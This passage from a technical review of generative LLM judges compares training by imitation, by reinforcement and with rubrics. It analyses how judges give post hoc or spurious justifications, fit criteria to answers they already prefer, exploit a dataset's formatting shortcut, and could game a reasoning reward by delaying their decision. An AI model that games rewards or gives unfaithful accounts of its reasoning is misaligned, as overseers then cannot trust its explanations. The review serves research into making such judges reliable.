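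The outcome also depended on what the model had learned before reinforcement learning. For eight puzzle types on which both scores had ended near zero, Yu and colleagues first trained the model on a stronger model's explanations, without the final answers, and then applied the same answer-only reward. With 64 explanations, causal importance ended at about 0.4, compared with 0.05 without this stage, and sufficiency reached about 0.65. Accuracy also ended higher.

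A separate experiment left out the explanations and added either causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Rewarding one generally improved the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same. Both methods might help judges, but a reward for causal importance would carry an extra risk because it measures whether the text changes the verdict, not whether the reasons are true. A judge could earn the reward by delaying its decision until the end of a weak rationale.

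## Judges that copy a stronger model's critiques and judges trained by reinforcement

A model's training before reinforcement can affect how the reward changes its reasons, as Yu and colleagues found on their puzzles. Developers can train a judge to imitate a stronger model's critiques, or let it write its own and reward it when its verdict is right. Many training recipes do both. Either method can produce post hoc justifications, but in different ways.

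### Learning from a teacher's critiques

Researchers call the imitation of a stronger model distillation. The stronger model, or teacher, writes a critique and a verdict for each labelled comparison. The developers keep the texts that end in the labelled verdict, and the judge trains to reproduce them token by token. If ξ is the comparison and y is a kept text of T tokens, with the verdict at the end, training minimises

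$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(y_t\mid \xi, y_{<t})$$

where y<sub><t</sub> stands for the tokens before y<sub>t</sub>. The verdict takes up only a token or two of a text that may run to hundreds, so most of this loss comes from the critique. Distillation therefore constrains the wording of the reasons, which a verdict-only reward does not. But it trains the judge to resemble the teacher, and a judge can learn to write "Answer A miscounts the months" without counting anything. JudgeLM, an earlier judge of this type, learned from scores and explanations that GPT-4 had written, according to Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Reasoning Model*.

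Teachers also make mistakes, mostly on hard comparisons. Developers can discard these cases, which leaves the student with easier examples, or they can tell the teacher the right answer and ask for a critique that supports it. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) used the second method. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged just under 9,000 comparisons and got about 25% wrong, mainly harder conversational ones. For each of these, OpenAI's o3 received the comparison, the failed critique and the correct answer, and wrote a new critique that reached that answer.

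So roughly 2,200 of the critiques justify an answer that o3 already had, and these are mostly for the comparisons where careful checking matters most. The other 6,500 or so are Claude's own judgments with correct verdicts. Some of these probably have poor reasons too, since a third of Claude's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 did.

### What a student learns from justifications

Suppose the teacher always knows the label v* and draws each critique r from a distribution q(r | ξ, v*). A student that imitates these texts perfectly will produce critiques and verdicts with the probabilities

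$$\pi(r,v\mid\xi)=p(v\mid\xi)\,q(r\mid\xi,v)$$

where p(v | ξ) is how often v is the label among comparisons that the student can't tell apart from ξ. The student writes its critique before the verdict, but its output looks like that of a debater who picks a side and then argues for it. The term q describes the arguing, and the teacher's critiques are good lessons in that. The term p describes the judging, which the teacher didn't have to do.

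What the student learns from the critiques depends on whether it can find the mistakes they describe. If one solution has a mistake in the seventh line and the student can find it, the critiques teach it to look for such mistakes. If it can't, it still has to write a critique. It may choose an answer in its opening words based on length, and then name a specific fault because the teacher's critiques always did. Asking the student for an early verdict, as in the tests described earlier, would show how often this happens.

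*GRAM-R²* uses this method on a large scale, with a separate model writing a justification for each label. Wang and colleagues trained that model on about 40,500 comparisons with written reasons, then used it to justify the labels of a million more. In their sample format, the justification begins by rating one answer "mostly helpful" and the other "partially helpful", so a student model that copies it indicates which answer is better almost immediately.

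To avoid stock phrases, the researchers sample several justifications for each label and rank them by

$$\text{score}=-\frac{\log \pi(r\mid \xi,v)}{\log \pi(r)}$$

The numerator uses the probability of the justification given the comparison and the label, and the denominator uses its probability without either. Both logarithms are negative, so the score is at most zero, and higher is better. Suppose two justifications each have a log-probability of −100 in context. One mentions a detail of answer A and falls to −200 without the context, so it scores −0.5. The other could fit any comparison and falls only to −110, so it scores −0.91. The filter favours the specific justification. However, an invented fault can be just as specific to the comparison as a real one, and the score does not measure whether the fault exists.

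The finished judge then goes through three rounds of self-training, each on 500,000 unlabelled comparisons. The judge predicts a label, the justifying model writes reasons for it, and the judge retrains on both. The justifying model's reasons replace any reasons the judge had for its prediction. If the prediction is wrong, the justifying model writes reasons for the wrong answer. To limit such errors, Wang and colleagues take a majority vote over several predictions, drop low-confidence ones, and discard badly formed justifications.

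### Learning from the judge's own attempts

Guo and colleagues trained their judge by reinforcement without any critiques to copy. The judge writes a long thinking trace and then a verdict, and receives +1 if the verdict matches the label and −1 if not. With GRPO this is equivalent to the reward of 1 or 0, because standardising the rewards within a group gives the same advantages. The roughly 420,000 training comparisons included existing preference data, pairs that GPT-4o had labelled, and pairs of right and wrong answers to questions that a program could check.

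However, their starting model had already learned to reason by imitation. It was one of the smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on 800,000 examples from its large reasoning model, R1. The judge therefore got a style of reasoning from R1, even though R1 was not judging answers.

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, started from ordinary Llama models instead. They used GRPO with a reward for correct verdicts, and in one variant the judge had to be right with the answers in both orders. Their 22,000 comparisons are synthetic. For 17,000 of them, a language model altered a user's request and answered the altered version, which became the losing answer. The other 5,000 pair right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. So in most of the comparisons, the researchers know that the losing answer is worse because it answers a different request, but the reward does not use this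 information. *JudgeLRM* (2025) also relied on reinforcement alone, starting from small Qwen models and using JudgeLM's training data.

EvalPlanner learns from pairs of judgments by direct preference optimization (DPO). In DPO, the developers take a preferred text y⁺ and a rejected text y⁻ for the same input, and training minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid\xi)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid\xi)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid\xi)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid\xi)}\right)$$

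Here π₀ is the starting model and β controls how far the judge may move from it. If developers choose the pairs by verdict alone, DPO has the same weakness as a verdict-only reward. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, EvalPlanner uses two rounds of DPO and has the judge plan its evaluation before carrying it out.

In all of these methods, a correct guess can reinforce the reasons that came with it. Long thinking traces add another difficulty, because the judge can argue for both sides before settling on one. Guo and colleagues give an example in which it is unclear whether a problem calls for multiplication or exponentiation. In its trace, the judge first calls exponentiation more probable, which favours the first answer, then leans towards multiplication and picks the second. In the short text after the trace, it writes that the second answer "correctly interpreted it as multiplication".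 Someone reading only that text would not learn that the judge had earlier thought exponentiation more likely.

The researchers see such traces as more thorough. They counted how many of the judge's outputs contained words such as "wait" and "alternatively". Signs of reflection appeared in 63.3% of outputs, up from 52.8% for the untrained model, and signs of comparing options in 89.8%, up from 85.3%. This shows a change in style, but a judge can write "wait" without finding an error.

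Another of their results is better evidence that the thinking affects the verdict. When the researchers cut the trace off at different lengths, accuracy on RewardBench rose with length. The verdict was therefore not always fixed at the start, but without a control that replaces the trace with filler text, it is unclear whether the trace's content or only its length raised accuracy.

### Imitation, reinforcement and both

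Benchmark scores of finished judges are a poor guide to which training method works better. Chen and colleagues list RewardBench scores of 74.5% for Prometheus 2, 75.2% for JudgeLRM and 82.8% for Critique-out-Loud, but these judges differ in much more than their training method. Chen and colleagues also made a fairer comparison, in which they started from one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and changed only the training. RMB, the last column in the table, tests helpfulness and harmlessness in everyday situations.

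| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Labels only, about 9,000 comparisons | 88.8% | 74.8% | 66.9% |
| Imitation, same comparisons | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% |
| Labels only, all comparisons | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| Reinforcement only | 90.8% | not reported | not reported |
| Imitation, then reinforcement | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% |

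"Labels only" means the judge learned to output a verdict without writing anything first. The reinforcement-only judge used the same instructions as the last judge, which include writing its own criteria.

The researchers conclude that reinforcement alone is not enough and that imitation improves performance "across all axes". On RewardBench, however, imitation added only 0.6 points to what reinforcement had achieved. It raised accuracy on ordinary conversation from 92.3% to 95.3% but lowered accuracy on reasoning from 96.3% to 95.2%. On RMB, imitation alone achieved most of the gain over training on labels, with far fewer comparisons.

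An experiment in *J1* suggests that a difference of 0.6 points could easily be chance. Whitehouse and colleagues changed the reward for a wrong verdict from 0 to −1. If GRPO standardised the rewards as usual, this should have had no effect. Yet accuracy fell from 73.4% to 70.8% on RM-Bench and from 48.3% to 42.0% on a test of 205 comparisons, but rose from 42.0% to 44.9% on JudgeBench. The researchers interpret these results as a slight loss from penalising wrong verdicts, but the results may instead show how much two nearly identical training runs can differ.

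*J1* also compares reinforcement with two alternatives. One, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same data, so that comparison is fairly well controlled. The other is a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, but which had not been trained to judge.

| Model | PPE-Preference | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of R1, 8B | 59.4% | 69.3% | 30.5% |
| EvalPlanner, 8B | 55.5% | 68.1% | 30.2% |
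| J1, 8B | 60.3% | 73.4% | 42.0% |
| Imitation of R1, 70B | 66.1% | 80.8% | 46.0% |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | 65.6% | 82.1% | 56.6% |
| J1, 70B | 66.3% | 82.7% | 60.0% |

In the JudgeBench column, a comparison counts as correct only if the judge is right in both orders, so guessing scores well below 50%. Reinforcement did best throughout, but at the larger size it led EvalPlanner by less than one point on the first two benchmarks.

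All these scores are for verdicts. They can still help to show where the written reasons matter, because some of the studies include a judge that writes none. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, a judge trained on labels alone came within half a point of the full recipe on RewardBench, but seven points behind on RMB. Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison with two 32-billion-parameter judges that had the same starting model and training data:

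| RewardBench category | Verdict only | Thinking, then verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 96.1% | 94.7% |
| Hard chat | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Safety | 89.5% | 90.7% |
| Reasoning | 90.9% | 98.3% |

Thinking helped a great deal on reasoning problems, but the judge that wrote nothing was more accurate on both kinds of conversation. *GRAM-R²* shows a similar pattern. Its 8-billion-parameter judge beat a plain generative judge by 8.7 points on the mathematics part of RM-Bench but by only 1.2 on chat, despite also training on extra unlabelled data. In *JudgeLRM*, the advantage of reinforcement over supervised fine-tuning was larger in domains where more of the tasks needed reasoning.

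Rewarding only the verdict therefore gives these judges little incentive to write good reasons on requests for advice or conversation, and their reasons are more likely to drift there than on mathematics problems.

These papers show the judges' reasons only through examples. In one from Chen and colleagues, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. A judge trained by reinforcement alone prefers answer A because its list is comprehensive and clearly organised. The judge that first imitated Claude and o3 gives accuracy the most weight and correctly chooses B, because it says some of A's symptoms, including vision loss, are not typical. The researchers present this as judgment based on content. But sickle-cell disease can damage the retina and cause vision loss, so this reason is doubtful at best. The judge has learned to include fact checks in its medical critiques, but those checks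 may not be reliable.

### Three finished judges

Lai and colleagues graded the reasons given by judges that followed both routes. The table gives their spurious correctness, the share of correct verdicts whose rationale misses what decided the comparison. All three judges have about 32 billion parameters and finished their training with a reward for the verdict alone.

| Judge | Starting model | Copied critiques of answers first | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE-Preference |
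|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | yes | 32.9% | 18.3% | 30.0% |
| RM-R1-DS-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | no | 50.7% | 25.0% | 46.5% |
| RRM-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | no | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

Chen and colleagues made the first two judges, and Guo and colleagues made RRM-32B. The judge trained to imitate critiques did best on every benchmark. RRM-32B did worst, even though its verdicts on RewardBench 2 were the most accurate, at 88.5%. We would expect this if imitating good critiques gives a judge better habits that later reinforcement preserves.

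But the gap between the two judges that did not copy critiques is also large, at 8 to 16 points. They share a starting model and a type of reward, so something else must explain that gap, and it could also explain part of the gap between them and RM-R1-Qwen-32B.

Training data is one possibility. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of Skywork, a preference dataset both teams used, every losing answer contained a formatting marker that no winning answer had. A judge could learn to pick the winner from the marker alone. Chen and colleagues removed this part of the dataset. Guo and colleagues don't mention removing it, and Skywork made up five eighths of the training mixture for RRM-32B. If they left it in, nearly a fifth of the judge's training comparisons had this shortcut, mostly in mathematics and code, where checking the answers would otherwise have helped most.

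The two RM-R1 judges used the same cleaned preference data but had different starting models and instructions. The Qwen version is told to state explicit criteria and to quote or summarize each answer, while the DeepSeek version is mainly told to give a verdict. A judge that has to quote the answers is more likely to name the decisive fault, regardless of what it learned from Claude and o3.

The grading may also favour the Qwen version. Lai and colleagues don't say whether their grader was given the thinking traces or only the text after them. If it was given only the later text, judges that do most of their analysis in the trace would seem to have poorer reasons than they do. A judge that learned to write like other leading models may also match Gemini 3 Pro's reference rationales more easily.

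A direct test would train copies of one model on the same comparisons with the same instructions, some by imitation, some by reinforcement and some by both. Within the imitation group, some copies would learn from critiques by a teacher that knew the label, and the others from critiques by a teacher that did not. Grading the reasons given by every copy and by the untrained model would then separate the effect of the training method from that of the original model.

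## Judges that write their own principles and rubrics

RM-R1-Qwen-32B gave better reasons than the other two finished judges, possibly because its instructions told it to state its criteria. Several teams have built judges that first list criteria for the request, then assess the answers against them, and finally give a verdict. Researchers call these lists principles or rubrics, and some rubrics also give each criterion a weight.

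A judge that writes its rubric after reading both answers can choose criteria that favour the answer it prefers. An exam's marking scheme limits what an examiner can reward, partly because someone wrote it before the students sat the exam.

### Principles written after reading the answers

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge called DeepSeek-GRM to write its own principles. (This is a different team from the one behind RM-Bench.) The judge reads the request and any number of answers, writes principles, and applies them in a critique. It then gives each answer a whole-number score from 1 to 10, and the answer with the highest score wins.

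The design grew out of a small experiment. For each comparison, the researchers had GPT-4o write principles and score the answers four times, and they kept the principles whose scores agreed with the label. They then tested two models. On the hard chat part of RewardBench, Gemma-2-27B's accuracy was 59.1% with no principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself and 68.0% with the filtered ones. GPT-4o's accuracy in the same three conditions was 76.1%, 75.9% and 77.8%. On a test of instruction-following, the models' own principles slightly lowered accuracy, and the filtered ones raised it by little more than a percentage point.

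Liu and colleagues conclude that proper principles lead to better scores. But the filtered principles came from a model that had read the answers, and the filter kept them because they had led to the labelled verdict. Some probably helped because they suited the request, but others may have helped only because they favoured the labelled answer.

Self-Principled Critique Tuning trains a judge in two stages. In the first, existing models write several judgments of each comparison. The researchers discard the judgments that pick the wrong answer and the comparisons the models always get right, then train the judge on the rest. For some comparisons, they also tell the model which answer is best and keep its judgment if it agrees. They noticed that models given this hint sometimes took shortcuts in their critiques, especially on reasoning tasks.

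The second stage is reinforcement learning with GRPO. A judgment earns +1 if it gives the highest score to the answer labelled best, and −1 otherwise. The reward depends only on the verdict, so it doesn't constrain the principles.

To use more computation on a comparison, the researchers sample k judgments and add up the scores. If S<sub>i,j</sub> is the score that judgment j gives to answer i, the final score is

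$$S_i^{*}=\sum_{j=1}^{k}S_{i,j}$$

Suppose three judgments give answer A scores of 7, 6 and 8, and answer B scores of 8, 7 and 4. B scores higher in two of the three judgments, but A wins 21 to 19 when the scores are added. Each judgment can use different principles, so the combined verdict has no single rationale. Someone who wants to know why A won has to read all three judgments, two of which favor B.

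Another model, which the researchers call a meta reward model, chooses which judgments to count. They say it identifies whether the principles and critique are correct, but they trained it only on whether the scores picked the labelled answer, so it predicts whether a verdict is correct without checking the reasons.

### How much the criteria add to accuracy

Liu and colleagues also trained a version of the judge that wrote no principles. The table gives average accuracy over four test sets.

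| Version | Most probable judgment | Eight judgments combined |
|---|---|---|
| With principles | 69.9% | 70.6% |
| Without principles | 67.5% | 68.0% |

Principles added about 2.5 points in both columns. Combining eight judgments added 0.7 points with principles and 0.5 without, although the researchers had expected varied principles to make combining judgments more useful. Combining 32 judgments raised accuracy to 71.0%, and combining only the half that the meta reward model selected raised it to 72.8%.

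RM-R1 uses a version of this design called chain of rubrics. It prompts the judge to classify each request as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning task, the judge solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its solution. For chat, the judge writes criteria, weights them, justifies both the criteria and the weights, and then compares the answers. The reward is again +1 or −1, based only on the verdict.

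Chen and colleagues tested these instructions on judges trained by reinforcement learning without an earlier imitation stage. Telling the judge to write a rubric, or its own solution, raised accuracy on RewardBench from 89.5% to 90.1%. Accuracy rose by about one point on hard chat and on safety, and fell by 0.2 points on reasoning. Adding the classification step brought the average to 90.8%, mostly because accuracy on reasoning improved. Differences this small could be due to chance, as the nearly identical runs in *J1* showed.

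A judge can be accurate without writing criteria. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) introduced scalar models, which output a score and no text, and its 8-billion-parameter version averages 80.2% on the four test sets where DeepSeek-GRM reached 72.8%. The two differ in starting model and training data, so the gap doesn't show that principles are useless. But because accuracy doesn't require written criteria, the case for them depends largely on whether readers can learn from them why the judge chose as it did.

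### Two sets of weights, two verdicts

In the sickle-cell example from the previous section, RM-R1 gave accuracy a weight of 40%, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%. It discussed the answers in words without scoring them, so the scores in the table below are invented. Answer A lists more symptoms, but Answer B explains the ones it lists.

| Criterion | Score of A | Score of B | RM-R1's weights | Alternative weights |
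|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6 | 8 | 40% | 30% |
| Comprehensiveness | 9 | 7 | 30% | 40% |
| Clarity | 7 | 7 | 20% | 20% |
| Helpfulness | 7 | 7 | 10% | 10% |
| **Weighted total, A against B** | | | **7.2 against 7.4** | **7.5 against 7.3** |

B wins with RM-R1's weights and A wins with the alternative, though both sets of weights are reasonable. RM-R1's justification for its choice was that correct information is crucial in medicine, but the alternative could equally be justified on the grounds that someone checking for a disease must not miss a symptom.

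The total for answer y is a sum over the criteria c, each with a weight w<sub>c</sub> and a score s<sub>c</sub>(y):

$$S(y)=\sum_c w_c\,s_c(y)$$

In the example, S(B) − S(A) is twice the weight of accuracy minus twice the weight of comprehensiveness, so the criterion with the larger weight decides the verdict. More generally, the choice of weights can reverse the verdict unless one answer is at least as good as the other on every criterion.

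A judge that already favors response A can write a rubric in which A wins. Every later step will follow from the rubric, and a second reader who sees only the rationale will correctly infer the verdict. Verdict-only training doesn't discourage this, because the judge earns the same reward whether it chose the verdict before or after setting the rubric's weights.

The judge can choose the scores as freely as the weights. Since vision loss can be a symptom after all, A might deserve 8 for accuracy instead of 6, and it would then win under both sets of weights.

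There is evidence from software that an answer can shape the criteria a model writes. In *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a language model drafted rubrics for judging bug fixes, using one correct fix as a guide. The drafts fitted that fix so closely that the judge rejected many valid alternatives. Its agreement with human raters was only fair, with a kappa of 0.38, until people edited the rubrics. That fix was at least known to be correct, whereas a judge that fits criteria to its own early preference may be fitting them to a wrong answer.

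### Whether judges follow the criteria they state

Even a well-chosen rubric has no effect if the judge decides on other grounds. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) tested this by asking judges for an overall preference and separate preferences on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness. Across the models being compared, style scores correlated perfectly with overall scores, while conciseness scores correlated only weakly. This suggests that the judges weighted the five criteria very unequally without being told to. It does not prove that style decided the verdicts, because models with better style may also be better in other ways.

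A more general measure is schematic adherence, which *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) defines as the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its own scores on the criteria can explain. It is the higher R² of two regression models, one of which allows for interactions between criteria. Earlier work cited there found values from 0.10 for DeepSeek-R1-32B to 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini. No simple weighting of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores on its stated criteria would come close to reproducing its verdicts.

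Noisy scores can also produce a low value. A high value doesn't show that the scores led to the verdict, because a judge that has already chosen a response can score it higher on every criterion. The measure is therefore better for detecting that a judge ignored its rubric than for confirming that the judge followed it.

Some judges are given their criteria, so they can't choose criteria to suit a verdict, but they still have to interpret them. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites findings that language models often rely on their own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in their instructions. Under EvalPlanner's instructions, printed in *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), the judge must follow a given plan step by step and use nothing else. But the judge still writes the verdict and can depart from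 the plan without saying so.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether a rubric's wording influences judges' decisions. The researchers used HealthBench, a medical benchmark with human-written rubrics, and a similar benchmark for research tasks. They could predict judges' decisions from the rubric text alone. This is partly expected, since few answers will meet a demanding criterion. But if the wording of a criterion also makes a judge more likely to say yes, a rubric can influence the verdict without making the judge read the answer more closely.

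### Rubrics written from the request alone

The simplest way to stop a judge from fitting its criteria to an answer is to have it write the criteria before it sees any answers. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) includes such a judge as a baseline. The judge first reads only the request, works out what a strong answer would need and how answers are likely to fail, and writes four to seven questions that someone could check independently. The same model then scores both answers.

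Other teams train a separate rubric writer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenRubrics*, had a language model read a request, its answers and the preference label, and write criteria that explained the preference. Some were hard rules the user had stated, and others were broader principles such as sound reasoning. The same model then judged the answers with the rubric, and the researchers kept the rubric if the verdict matched the label. They used these examples to train a writer that is given only the request, and a judge that applies the writer's rubrics.

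The researchers illustrate the method with a request for a vivid character description in fewer than two paragraphs. Two judges without a rubric chose the longer answer for its detail, although it broke the limit. The trained rubric writer had listed the limit as a hard rule, so the judge using its rubric checked the length and chose the shorter answer. The writer took the rule from the request and had no information about which answer the rule would favour.

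This pair of models averaged 70.1% over ten test sets, compared with 57.7% for the starting model with no extra training. Since the researchers trained both the writer and the judge, the gain is not due to the rubrics alone. Their filter is also lenient, because a judge that is right 75% of the time without a rubric will pass about three quarters of the rubrics it ignores. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which uses a similar filter for image generation and other multimodal tasks, calls it only a "weak safeguard".

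Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained the rubric writer and the judge alternately. In each round, the judge is trained first, with the writer fixed, and is rewarded for reaching the correct verdict and for addressing every criterion in writing. The writer is then trained with the judge fixed, and receives 1 if its rubric leads the judge to the labelled verdict and 0 otherwise. Average accuracy on the same ten test sets rose to 74.8%. It was 72.4% when the writer was trained first in each round, which the researchers attribute to the noisier signal from a weaker judge.

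They also removed the reward for addressing every criterion. Accuracy fell to 72.6%, but most of the fall came from one test of precise instructions, where accuracy dropped from 41.9% to 25.6%. When the judge took a majority vote over five judgments, the average difference shrank to 0.7 points. Rewarding the judge for addressing every criterion therefore seems to help mainly when the user has set exact requirements.

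The rubric writer's reward still depends only on whether the judge's verdict matches the label. If the judge tends to choose the longer answer whenever a rubric mentions thoroughness, and the labels favour long answers, the writer will learn to mention thoroughness. A writer that sees only the request can still fit its criteria to patterns across the whole dataset, though not to a single comparison.

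Two papers separate the quality of the criteria from their success at predicting labels. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) also rewards its rubric writer when the preferred answer scores higher, but treats faithfulness to the task as a separate target and measures both. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a reward for predicting preferences does not ensure that the criteria are weighted correctly. For emotional support conversations, it adds a check that the kind of support appearing most often in the preferred reply gets the highest weight. This ties the weights to something observable, but the most frequent kind of support may not be the most important, since a reply can contain one decisive expression of sympathy and several minor suggestions.

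In *Generative Reward Modeling via Synthetic Criteria Preference Learning*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) organise a judge's training around a preference tree based on criteria. They were concerned that developers can't guarantee that the reasoning they generate for training is correct.

Rubrics written without people can also miss what matters. *RubricBench* (2026) compared rubrics from human annotators with rubrics from a model:

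| Who applied the rubric | Human rubrics | Model's rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemini | 83.0% | 54.0% |

Even people did little better than guessing when they used the model's rubrics, so they evidently followed criteria that led them to wrong answers. In one case, the rubric put literal obedience to the request above safety, which led to accepting content that broke the safety policy. High accuracy under the human rubrics doesn't by itself show that those criteria were right, since a rubric fitted to the labels would also score well.

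Reading the answers before writing the rubric also has an advantage. An answer may recommend a software option that does not exist, and a judge that has seen only the request is unlikely to list that fault, although "the answer must be accurate" would cover it. To separate this advantage from the judge's tendency to fit criteria to the answer it prefers, a researcher could have the judge write one rubric before reading the answers and another afterwards, then have a separate model score the answers under each. The researcher would compare the scores on pairs where the judge's early verdict is wrong. If the later rubric supports the wrong answer more often than the earlier one does, reading the answers has shifted the criteria towards the judge's existing preference.

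### Separate scorers, exchanged rubrics and fixed rules

Having a different model apply the rubric stops the judge from adjusting the scores to suit its own choice. *OpenRubrics* includes tests in which GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rubrics and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite applied them. Average accuracy was 71.3%, compared with 64.9% for judging without a rubric. Nearly half of the gain came from the test of precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 13.2% to 42.5%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 89.6% to 79.6%. Part of the gain may be due to help from GPT-4.1-mini, so a fairer control would have Gemini write its own rubrics.

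In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 writes the rubric by default and Claude Sonnet 5.5 applies it. Sonnet never sees two versions of the same output together, so it can't favour one by comparing them. The two models may still share preferences because they come from the same company.

Exchanging rubrics tests whether they affect the verdict. Suppose a judge compares the two answers about ocean animals using a rubric for a letter of condolence. If swapped rubrics change its verdicts no more often than resampling with the original rubric does, the rubrics had little influence. But a sensible judge may ignore a rubric that doesn't suit the request. A more revealing test would take two judgments of the same comparison that reached different verdicts, exchange their rubrics, and have the judge continue from there. Both rubrics would suit the request, so if the verdicts switched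 along with the rubrics, that would show the criteria mattered.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes related tests of whether a judge assesses each criterion in a list separately. The judge first decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The researchers then add, remove or reorder other criteria, or append criteria from unrelated conversations. The judge's decision on an original criterion should stay the same, because neither that criterion nor the answer has changed.

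The strongest constraint is to have a program, not the judge, decide the final verdict. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge sees one answer and one criterion at a time and decides whether the answer meets it. A program then adds up the results using the rubric's weights, and the answer with the higher total wins. The results for each criterion are the reasons for the verdict, so changing enough of them must change it. DeepSeek-GRM also derives its verdict by a rule, but the rule applies only to its overall scores, which don't have to follow its principles.

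The rule doesn't specify where the weights come from. DeCert, the method by Sun and colleagues, fixes them in advance. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* avoids weights by requiring an output to pass every check, so a good answer can fail because of one unimportant check. Ties are also possible, and they are likely when a short rubric has only yes-or-no criteria. In *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, the rubric writer gets no reward for a tie, which encourages it to find criteria that separate the answers. This is useful if the answers differ in quality, but if they are equally good, it rewards the writer for finding a trivial difference.

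Bias can also enter when a judge decides whether an output meets each criterion. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured outputs from their own model family even on criteria that a program could check. The bias was much weaker than when judges compared two outputs directly, and about as strong as when they scored a single output without a rubric. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it.

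## Rewarding agreement with reference reasons

Developers can also make the quality of the written reasons part of the reward. Three papers from 2026 did this by comparing the judge's reasons with a reference rationale for the same pair of answers. Their rewards build on measures already described: the matching behind rationale consistency, the pass-or-fail check behind spurious correctness, and the F1 score for core arguments. Once such a measure becomes a reward, the judge learns to do whatever raises it, which may or may not improve its judgments.

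### Three formulas

Let V be 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 if not. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang and colleagues multiply V by the average precision of the judge's list of reasons:

$$R=V\times\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{k=1}^{n}P_k\,m_k$$

Here H is the list of human reasons, n is the number of reasons the judge gives, m<sub>k</sub> is 1 if the judge's k-th reason matches a human one and 0 if not, and P<sub>k</sub> is the share of the judge's first k reasons that match. Suppose there are four human reasons and the judge gives five. If its first and third reasons match, the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or 0.42. If its fourth and fifth match instead, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4, or 0.16. The researchers chose this score because it rewards a judge for putting the most important reasons first.

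A reason that matches no reference reason lowers this score only if a matching reason comes after it. A judge whose first two reasons match gets 0.5, whether it stops there or adds ten false ones. The formula therefore discourages padding at the start of the list but not at the end, and training does not set a fixed length for the list.

R-Align, the method of Lai and colleagues, replaces the average precision with a pass or fail:

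$$R=V\times m$$

The term m is 1 if the meta-judge finds the decisive reasons from the reference in the judge's rationale. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for all the training comparisons. Using it to grade every judgment during training would have cost too much, so the open model GPT-OSS-120B graded them.

RM-NLHF, the method in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, adds a bonus to the ordinary reward:

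$$R=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if the output has the wrong format}\\ 0 & \text{if the verdict is wrong}\\ 1+\lambda b & \text{if the verdict is right}\end{cases}$$

The bonus term b is 1 if the F1 score against the human critique is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. A correct verdict with a poor critique still earns a reward of 1 here, but earns nothing under R-Align.

None of the formulas gives credit for good reasons when the verdict is wrong. Wang and colleagues justify this for RM-NLHF by their earlier finding that wrong verdicts almost always came with flawed critiques. Because they withhold this credit, the formulas also don't correct for mistaken labels. A judge that rejects a wrongly labelled answer for a sound reason gets zero, as it would under a verdict-only reward.

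### The eight judgments rescored

In the earlier group of eight judgments, six verdicts matched the label, but only two of those came with correct reasons. R-Align gives these two a reward of 1 and the other six judgments a reward of 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so after standardising, the two rewarded judgments get an advantage of +1.73 and the rest get −0.58.

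The table compares this with the other rewards. For the product of verdict and average precision, it assumes that the sound judgments have an average precision of 0.5 and the four flawed ones with correct verdicts have 0.1. For RM-NLHF, it assumes that λ is 1. (R-Align's own experiments used PPO, which doesn't standardise rewards in this way, so its column shows what the reward would do under GRPO.)

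| Judgments | Verdict only | Average precision | R-Align | RM-NLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two with correct verdict and reasons | +0.58 | +1.69 | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Four with correct verdict, flawed reasons | +0.58 | −0.39 | −0.58 | 0 |
| Two with wrong verdict | −1.73 | −0.91 | −0.58 | −1.41 |

The verdict-only reward gave two thirds of the positive advantage to flawed reasons. Rewarding agreement with reference reasons gives them none, although for RM-NLHF this depends on λ. With λ at 0.5, the four judgments with flawed reasons get an advantage of +0.23.

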